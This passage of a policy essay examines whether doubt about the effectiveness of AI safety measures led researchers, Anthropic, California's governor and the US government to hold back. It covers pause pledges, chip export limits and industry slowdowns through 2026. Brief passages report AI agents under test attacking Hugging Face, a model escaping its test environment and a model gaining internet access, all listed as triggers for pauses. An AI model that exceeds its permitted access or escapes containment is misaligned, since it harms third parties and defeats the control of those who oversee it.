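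Yudkowsky did not think getting people to listen would solve the problem. As Grace quotes him, if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, "that would just mean Facebook AI Research destroyed the world a year(?) later". In the June post he wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought restraint by all the powerful developers would only delay the disaster unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

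This is a belief in almost total displacement, but Yudkowsky did not conclude that people should do nothing. He measured dignity by how much someone's work improved the odds of survival, and a project that doubled tiny odds counted as much as one that doubled larger ones. He imagined a reader asking whether dignity meant accepting death and giving up the fight, and answered that giving up would hardly improve the odds. His view discouraged people from trying to persuade one company at a time. It left open a worldwide halt, which he thought would be enough in principle but did not expect to happen.

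Other users of LessWrong, the forum where he and many other alignment researchers published, objected to his view of government. One writer argued in 2022 that if alignment had no chance, policy was a neglected opportunity, with a better than even chance of working if people tried it seriously. The writer reasoned that big companies are few and easy to inspect, and that they have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Another user thought that if building advanced AI cost more than a billion dollars, regulators might have to watch fewer than twenty firms in the Western world, which would be much easier than supervising the whole financial sector.

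Sceptics replied by pointing to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The US government stopped funding some of this work in 2014 but resumed three years later. The sceptics thought this was an easier fight than regulating AI, and doubted that campaigners who couldn't win it would win the harder one. They also asked what exactly a law against dangerous AI would forbid, since an official couldn't tell whether a program was dangerous by reading it. One suggested that a limit on computing power might work better. President Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of this kind in October 2023, though only to decide which companies had to report to the government.

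In the same discussion, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch charity less than a year into its work, reported that leading newspapers had printed four of its six opinion articles about the danger. It had little money and nobody famous on its staff. Publishing articles is far from passing laws, and the charity was judging its own success, but it had at least tested whether newspapers would print its warnings.

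### People who worked on policy and stayed quiet

AI safety researchers did not neglect policy altogether. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set up a programme on AI governance in 2018, and its leader, Allan Dafoe, published a long research agenda that year. In 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for much of the work on alignment. The size of that grant suggests that the foundation did not think all policy futile.

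Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, made a similar point in reply to Grace. He agreed with many of her arguments but thought she had grouped together very different things, such as limiting access to computing power, agreeing on best practices and being more careful about releasing models. He wrote that many of these were already happening. He agreed that few people were working on slowing AI down in the strict sense of making its capabilities improve more slowly.

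Brundage also doubted that releasing fewer models would slow progress much. Computing had become cheaper largely for other reasons, such as demand from video games, and Google was treating DeepMind as a long-term investment that did not need to earn money immediately. He thought a shortage of good ideas and people to carry them out limited safety more than any unwillingness to slow down. His employer had an interest in that conclusion, but he gave specific reasons that others could check, and he acknowledged that this might change as companies came to depend more on selling powerful models.

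Some people who worked on policy avoided mentioning extinction for reasons that had little to do with futility. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington to work on policy, discussed this in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* in November 2023. Habryka said that in the preceding five years, people in AI governance were usually the loudest in urging others to stay out of the media and talk less about extinction in public. They feared that the whole group would look like clowns and be ignored later, and he thought they also wanted to keep the goodwill of the AI companies.

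OliviaJ had heard second-hand of one person who mentioned the risk of extinction to a congressional office, which then took that person less seriously. Other congressional staff had said that such talk would be poorly received. OliviaJ also saw some sense in keeping quiet if publicity might lead governments to speed AI up. These are fears that campaigning would do harm, which can justify holding back even when campaigning takes no resources. But one second-hand story and some staff opinions are weak evidence for a policy of silence that lasted years, and the silence prevented anyone from collecting more.

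In a discussion of *Our current big stupid*, a LessWrong post about preparing for wider agreement on the danger of AI, one contributor gave more ordinary reasons why the forum contained so little about policy. Some of the people discussing policy worked for governments and could not share their conversations, and most of the forum's best writing was technical. A historian who read only LessWrong would therefore underestimate how much policy work went on elsewhere.

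### "Far too pessimistic"

In the comments under *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote that "doomers" (people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely) had been "far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT". He said that he and others had warned them at the time. The long written debates between Ngo and Yudkowsky that MIRI published in late 2021 include such a warning. In them, Ngo accused Yudkowsky of picking out pessimistic interpretations.

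A reply came from someone, apparently Eli Tyre, who had taught at the Center for Applied Rationality and done contract work for MIRI. He said he had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, but thought it too early to say how much of that pessimism had been justified, since governments might still do useless or even disastrous things. His main objection had been that he knew of no policy that seemed likely to help. He said people around him wanted positions of power without knowing what they would do with them, and he would have been happier if they had admitted they were carrying out only the first half of a plan.

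Having no good policy to propose is different from believing that policies fail. It can be an excellent reason not to lobby, but it is a poor reason not to look for a good policy, because if the most worried people all leave policy alone for lack of good ideas, they won't find any.

Tyre also said he had put too much trust in Yudkowsky's claims about how the world works when no clear model supported them. He described a wider habit of adopting the views of a few admired thinkers. If a hundred people doubt that governments will act, but most of them got the idea from the same person, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements.

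Ngo also thought that the regulatory interest of 2023 had not been feasible before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which makes his comment less damning. He thought people take the danger seriously only once they take the technology seriously. If so, the pessimists were right that governments would not have acted in 2018, but they wrongly assumed that this would never change. They would have missed years of preparation because of that mistake, but not the chance of an early law. Habryka was more critical. He thought campaigners could have spoken out at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015, when Bill Gates and Elon Musk were already worried. But he also took seriously the possibility that people would have laughed at the campaigners.

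### After ChatGPT

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, this time calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that more than 30,000 people signed the letter and that many who worked on AI policy strongly criticized it. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

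Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In Time magazine he called instead for an indefinite worldwide halt, though he said a six-month pause would be better than none. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who had kept quiet to avoid offending the companies had evidently overestimated how much the subject would offend them, at least by then.

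In late 2020 MIRI reported that its main line of research since 2017, most of which it kept secret, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?* cites this change as a reason for others to make the same shift. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

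This was a clear case of switching. MIRI's leaders took more political action because they had lost faith in technical research, and they did not first need to be confident that politics would work.

*How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* records a conversation between Soares and Habryka shortly after Britain held a summit on AI safety in November 2023. Soares said that governments were giving the danger more lip service than he had predicted, which had perhaps doubled the odds of survival, "from ~0% to ~0%". He saw no real constraints on AI companies, and he thought a new technical discovery might let developers get around rules based on computing power. He thought that even ten extra years would probably not be enough, because he had seen the previous ten produce very little and the projects he considered promising needed three to five decades.

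Habryka was more hopeful. He thought that regulation might slow AI as it has slowed many other industries, even if officials never properly understood the danger, and that someone might use an extra decade to find a solution he had missed. Soares agreed that ten more years were well worth having. They largely agreed on wanting a slowdown despite differing greatly about how much it would achieve, as you would expect when the harm is enormous and the measure demands little of them.

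In 2022, critics of campaigning warned that it would turn AI researchers into enemies of the safety community. Grace answered that many researchers shared the community's fears and did not want to destroy the world either. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which supports her view. However, the signers had seen far more capable models than anyone had in 2022, and they might have reacted differently then.

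### How much the belief explains

The belief that policy work was futile probably explains much of why Yudkowsky's circle did not campaign for a slowdown before 2023. Its members wrote the belief down beforehand, and Tyre says it shaped his attitude to policy. The belief explains much less about the people who did work on policy. Many of them thought they could achieve something and kept quiet about extinction because they feared spoiling their chances.

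It is hard to tell whether the burst of campaigning in 2023 resulted from a change of belief about whether policy could work, because ChatGPT changed too many things at once. It made officials more willing to listen, so campaigning both was and seemed more effective. It also made the danger feel closer and the subject less embarrassing to raise. Soares's case is easier to interpret because his hopes for policy had barely risen when MIRI turned to it. MIRI's opinion of the alternative, alignment research, had changed more. People may try a measure they expect to fail if they have nothing better to do, but for most of the period alignment researchers believed they had something better to do.

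Very little of this was strictly inaction. Some people did research, some entered government, and others joined or founded AI companies in the hope of making them more careful. That last choice may have made the danger worse, because researchers who doubted that anyone could slow the race sometimes ended up adding competitors to it. Tyre counted the existence of OpenAI and Anthropic among the main effects of people trying to reduce the risk, and he could not tell whether the result was good or bad.

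It is harder to judge whether their pessimism was mistaken, because almost nobody tested it when a test would have taken little effort. If a few groups like the Dutch one had started in several countries in 2016, they could have found out whether newspapers and legislators would listen. Meeting only ridicule might have made later campaigns harder, as the governance researchers feared, but a handful of opinion articles in one small country would have risked very little.

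## Have AI developers and governments held back because they thought safety measures would fail?

Researchers could only ask for a slowdown, but a developer can stop training its own models, and a government can order every developer on its territory to stop. Between 2024 and 2026, the AI company Anthropic, the governor of California and the US federal government each dropped, rejected or relaxed an AI safety measure, and in each case somebody involved argued that the measure would not work.

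### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards. In a footnote, the company added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk from its own models acceptable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, it said it was adopting its policy "unilaterally".

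From the start, the promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024 and kept the wider version in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

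Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old policy required Anthropic to have security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic now recommends that standard to the industry, and for its own part promises to research better security, keep central logs of its AI development and publish its findings. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

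Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If others carried on without strong safeguards, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. He was claiming that a pause would be futile, which is a weaker objection than the policy's argument that it could do harm.

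*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest defence. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next dangerous capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. He expected some companies close behind the leading ones to treat such a pause as an opportunity.

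Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm governments into acting. He expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. A company that stopped during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm. He added that the company leading a race can most credibly propose a draw, so one that falls behind may lose influence over the rules. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he didn't trust himself to define them in advance.

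He has reasonable evidence for the long period of uncertainty. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) also cites the research organisation RAND, which judged its highest level of computer security to be "currently not possible". But the minimum in Anthropic's old policy for its most advanced models was one level lower, so RAND's judgement doesn't show that Anthropic could not have met it.

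The evidence about rivals is much thinner. Karnofsky declined to name the companies he had in mind or estimate how much of Anthropic's work they would take up and how much less careful they would be. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether a pause would reduce or increase the danger. Anthropic, his employer, attributes the change to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem. An agreement might be enough if the companies would all prefer to slow down together, but stopping a company that wants to overtake the others would probably require a law.

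Anthropic's experience is some evidence against the view that a company achieves nothing by acting alone, because its first safety policy influenced its rivals. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such policies. Writing a policy is much easier than stopping work, though, so rivals that copied the policy might not have copied a pause.

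Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides doubt about a pause. Karnofsky described enormous pressure under the old policy to find that a model was not dangerous, because finding it dangerous would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Pressure that distorts a company's assessments is a good reason to rewrite a policy even if pauses work. Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake, and later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

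The belief came before the decision, as Karnofsky and the evaluation organisation METR had written in 2023 about cautious developers falling behind. An appendix to the new policy also suggests that the belief influenced the choice. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could dramatically accelerate research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all rivals with such models have strong safeguards, it promises to delay until it matches them. A company that rejected pauses only because less careful rivals would take its place would make exactly these exceptions. But the exceptions commit Anthropic to little, because it can rarely know how careful its rivals are, and Karnofsky himself expects the exceptions to have little effect either way.

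In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, argue that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They say a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting to high risk while justifying a release will attract much less attention. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without copying the new reports. They also think that if only governments can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. Although they were initially rather negative about the change, they had already thought a pause unlikely, and they ended up preferring an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

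Karnofsky did not believe a policy like this would make any frontier developer pause or slow down significantly, though OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. He also hoped the policy would become easier to revise. It apparently has, since Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July 2026.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise that it had not yet had to keep. It adopted a weaker measure and moved towards public reporting. Karnofsky did not think that current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and the company kept its existing safeguards. The change would become inaction if Anthropic later judged its own model to be dangerous, trained a stronger one anyway and did nothing except publish the judgement.

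### A veto in California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut down the models they controlled. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

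Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted that AI might pose catastrophic risks. But he thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also complained that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk.

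Newsom's phrase about false security combines two concerns. The first is that the bill would leave part of the danger untouched, which was certainly true. The second is that people would then relax and perhaps neglect the remaining danger, so the law might backfire, but Newsom gave no evidence that safety laws have this effect. If he mainly worried about small models, he could have signed the bill and asked for another to cover them.

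Supporters of the bill thought Newsom had exaggerated the burden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that the safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a dangerous gamble in a press release published by the California State Senate. He thought catastrophic threats might appear quickly, in which case waiting for a better bill could be harmful.

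Newsom continued to pursue AI regulation after the veto. He had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the preceding month, and on the day of the veto he announced that leading AI researchers would help the state write better rules. They published their final report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The law took effect in January 2026.

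Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to large models, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. It reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom therefore accepted a law that ignored small models a year after giving that as a reason for a veto. The legislature had removed the shutdown requirement and most of the legal liability, which suggests that he had objected more to the strictness of SB 1047 than to its narrow coverage. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the earlier bill, and Newsom pointed out in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may also have found transparency rules easier to defend because legislators can tighten them as they learn more. California did act, but about a year later and with a weaker law.

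### The federal government and China

In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. This is the displacement argument applied to countries, and like Anthropic's version it includes the claim that restraint could do harm. Two months later the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which made global dominance in AI a national goal.

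The worry had some basis. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, and China has the engineers and money to continue. But Vance's remark left out how fast China could advance if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers learn from published American research and depend heavily on American chip designs, so an American slowdown might also have slowed them.

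By September 2026, some heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace, but President Trump refused. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

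Someone whose only fear about slowing down is that China would carry on should want China to slow down too. The administration took a small step in that direction on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, by announcing a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments. Neither measure requires a slower pace, but both could make a later agreement easier. Trump made his remark about brakes the next day, so he was apparently not offering a joint slowdown.

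Other motives could explain the federal record at least as well. AI investment was supporting economic growth, and many officials disliked regulation on principle. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that companies could not compete under dozens of different sets of rules. Fear of China explains that order poorly, since SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, which hardly slows them down. Trump also seems to doubt that the danger calls for much action. Axios reported in September 2026 that he had called a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs. A leader who thinks the danger is under control can reject a slowdown without believing that it would fail.

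The federal position also supports the companies' doubts. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless the government was involved, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Federal officials said that the country could not slow down alone because of China. Nobody would slow down, even though each could be right about their own position.

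### Selling chips to China

Since October 2022, the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China. Officials justified the limits mainly by citing the chips' military uses. Some people who worry about AI risk also support the limits, because American companies could slow down with less fear of being overtaken if China had less computing power.

Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, developed a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in one quarter. In May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export limits "a failure". He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the limits had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

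The administration agreed in July 2025 to allow H20 sales again, and then arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a chip almost six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. The Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2026 but continued to block Nvidia's newest chips, so this was again a weaker measure rather than none.

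Huang's figures show that the limits hurt Nvidia, but not that Chinese developers had as much computing power as they would have had without the limits. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In June 2025 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of what Nvidia sells. Smuggling weakened the limits. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Even with smuggling on this scale, limits can still leave a country with far fewer chips than it wants.

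Huang also estimated that China could be a $50 billion market for Nvidia. Chinese companies would be unlikely to spend that much if they could already get equally good chips elsewhere. Huang and the administration's officials argued more convincingly that Chinese developers who depend on American chips give Huawei less money and less reason to improve. The limits might therefore slow China for a few years but strengthen it afterwards. Nobody can yet measure whether the later gain would exceed the earlier loss.

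Nvidia had an interest in persuading officials that the limits had failed. An official can sincerely accept a seller's argument, as legislators may have done with the tobacco companies' claims about plain packaging. But the administration tightened the limits in April and relaxed them in July, and little evidence about their effect appeared in between. The trade dispute, however, had changed. China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 decision was part of the deal to get them. The belief that the limits were futile probably made the concession easier to defend, but the magnets and the revenue could explain the decision on their own.

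### "Whether I do it or not"

Individuals have used the same argument to explain why they build a technology they fear. In June 2025 Elon Musk told an audience of young engineers that he had held back from AI and humanoid robots because of the danger, but then realised that their development was "happening whether I do it or not" and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month.

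Musk was consistent in supporting SB 1047 in August 2024, because the bill would have bound his own company as well as its rivals. But the belief that AI will arrive whatever he does is at most a reason to expect little from staying out. It is a reason to join only if he also expects to build AI more safely than others would or to influence them. Joining could still do harm, because a rich new competitor may make everyone else hurry.

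A private email gives better evidence that this belief affects decisions. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway", he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Seven months later the two men and several others founded OpenAI. Altman wasn't writing to defend himself publicly, since the email came out only years later, through Musk's lawsuit against the company. But he was trying to interest a rich partner, and ambition and curiosity also motivated him.

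After leaving Google in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

### Which of these is inaction?

| Decision | Stated doubt | Response | Other likely reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Others will cancel the effect, and less careful companies may lead | Weaker measure, with new public reports | Revenue; pressure on its risk assessments |
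| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Too small an effect, and a public that relaxes too soon | Delay, then a weaker law | Industry opposition; fear of strict rules |
| Federal government refuses to slow AI | China will cancel the effect and take the lead | Voluntary accord and talks with China | Economic growth; dislike of regulation; doubt about the danger |
| Federal government relaxes chip limits | Chinese chipmakers will cancel the effect and grow stronger | Weaker limits | Sales; rare earth magnets |
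| Musk builds AI | Others will do it anyway | Joins the race | Ambition; influence over the technology |

Displacement appears in every row except the veto. Fed officials, by contrast, had doubts about what their own tools would do to the economy. Nobody involved in the AI decisions argued that a pause by every developer would achieve nothing, so the decision-makers' doubts give little support to opponents of a binding agreement.

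The federal refusal to slow AI comes closest to inaction, because neither the accord nor the talks require anyone to slow down. But it is weak evidence that believing safety measures are futile leads to inaction, since Trump may not accept that the danger calls for a slowdown. Anthropic's decision is stronger evidence, because the company accepts that the danger is serious, had recorded its doubt years earlier and specified conditions under which it would still delay. However, it made that decision before it had a model it considered dangerous enough to require a pause.

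## How well founded is the doubt about AI safety measures?

People who doubt AI safety measures usually claim that the measures make an eventual disaster worse, that rivals undo the effect of one company's restraint, or that the safeguards don't work. Anthropic's leaders thought a pause by their company alone would do little good, and if they were right, giving up the promise to pause was not a mistake.

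### Do safety measures make the eventual disaster worse?

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip but not save her. If you hand it over, she falls from higher up. Similarly, safety measures that prevent early failures may let developers build more powerful AI, which does more damage when it eventually fails. The argument has four premises:

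- Sooner or later, AI will fail badly. The suggested threshold is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- A first failure by more powerful AI can be expected to leave things worse overall.
- You expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
- If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't take it.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues call this conclusion highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They don't extend the argument to safety measures in general, because some measures, such as sterilising a scalpel, don't help the thing made safer become more dangerous.

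Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices. They also think that near-perfect safety requires extreme precision, which doing damage does not. Even if AI strengthened attack and defence equally, a brief imbalance could be enough for a disaster.

Others hope to limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues expect this to run into the same limits, but they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea. The handles would help the climber up, so she would fall from higher up, but they would also give her something to grab as she fell.

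The remaining reply is that we should count every failure, not just the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be on the larger town. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they think the case of AI is less clear, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones, and AI that seems safe might attract more investment and so bring the final disaster sooner.

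The village example shows that the argument depends most on its second premise. AI's power at its first failure indicates how bad things will be overall only if that failure ends AI development, as a fall ends a climb. But developers might carry on after an early accident.

Suppose an early accident would do 10 units of harm and a later one, with more powerful AI, would do 100. Safeguards would prevent the early accident and have a 30 percent chance of preventing the later one, so the expected harm with them is 70. Without safeguards, the early accident happens. If it were certain to shock people into preventing the later one, the expected harm would be 10, and the safeguards would make things worse. If it had only a 20 percent chance of doing so, the expected harm would be 90, and the safeguards would be worth having. In this model, safeguards are better whenever they are at least as likely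 to prevent the later accident as the shock of an early one is.

An incident in July 2026 gives a little evidence about how people react to a warning. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, so the incident was far below the philosophers' threshold. It led to short pauses and calls for slower development, but OpenAI was training its latest models again within weeks. Thousands of deaths would probably provoke a much stronger reaction. Even so, leaving AI unsafe in the hope that a disaster would provoke that reaction would mean risking those lives.

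The argument also does not support doing nothing. If chalk is dangerous, the obvious alternative is to get the climber down. For AI, that would mean halting development, which would stop it from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think some safety measures increase the danger, but they don't expect AI to destroy humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, with people remaining in control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions on a vast scale, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

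Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call *nonproliferation*, which includes licences for building powerful AI, limits on exporting chips and bans on models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they think enforcement would require increasingly draconian measures. If the restrictions did work, many applications would depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. A society that relied on these restrictions would also be badly prepared if a model leaked.

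They recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Examples include early warning systems, reports of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and tighter control of materials for biological weapons. If governments do this, they are switching measures rather than doing nothing. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, says governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience and warns that policymakers who neglect it may be forced to adopt more onerous and less effective measures.

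Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence comes from expecting companies to catch a badly behaved system in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this expectation. It happened during a test, and OpenAI stopped some of its work and made repairs in response, but the agents had already attacked another company. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, so they favour policies that would do no harm even if their own view of AI were wrong. A short pause for repairs meets that standard more easily than a lasting restriction on who may build AI.

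### Do rivals cancel one company's restraint?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement describing each company as under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development across the industry. Despite this pressure, two companies held back some of their own work over the next few months.

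| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Length | Stated purpose or trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | A model's escape from its test environment |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Better alignment and security |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model that gained limited internet access |
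| October and November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and better alignment |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety in August. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October.

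On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises the three steps he proposed. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export limits. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. You would expect this from a company worried about displacement, because admitting evaluators would reduce its lead much less than slowing down would.

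Sam Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres, so he had a business reason to agree.

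Altman's pledge is an example of a rival copying a safety measure instead of exploiting it. Amodei thinks this happens often. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He isn't a neutral judge of his own strategy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention a practice because it helps them get the job. He also writes that companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

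Anthropic gave up more when it delayed its next model. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. No security incident forced the delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Small-scale research continued. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

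Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would require leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

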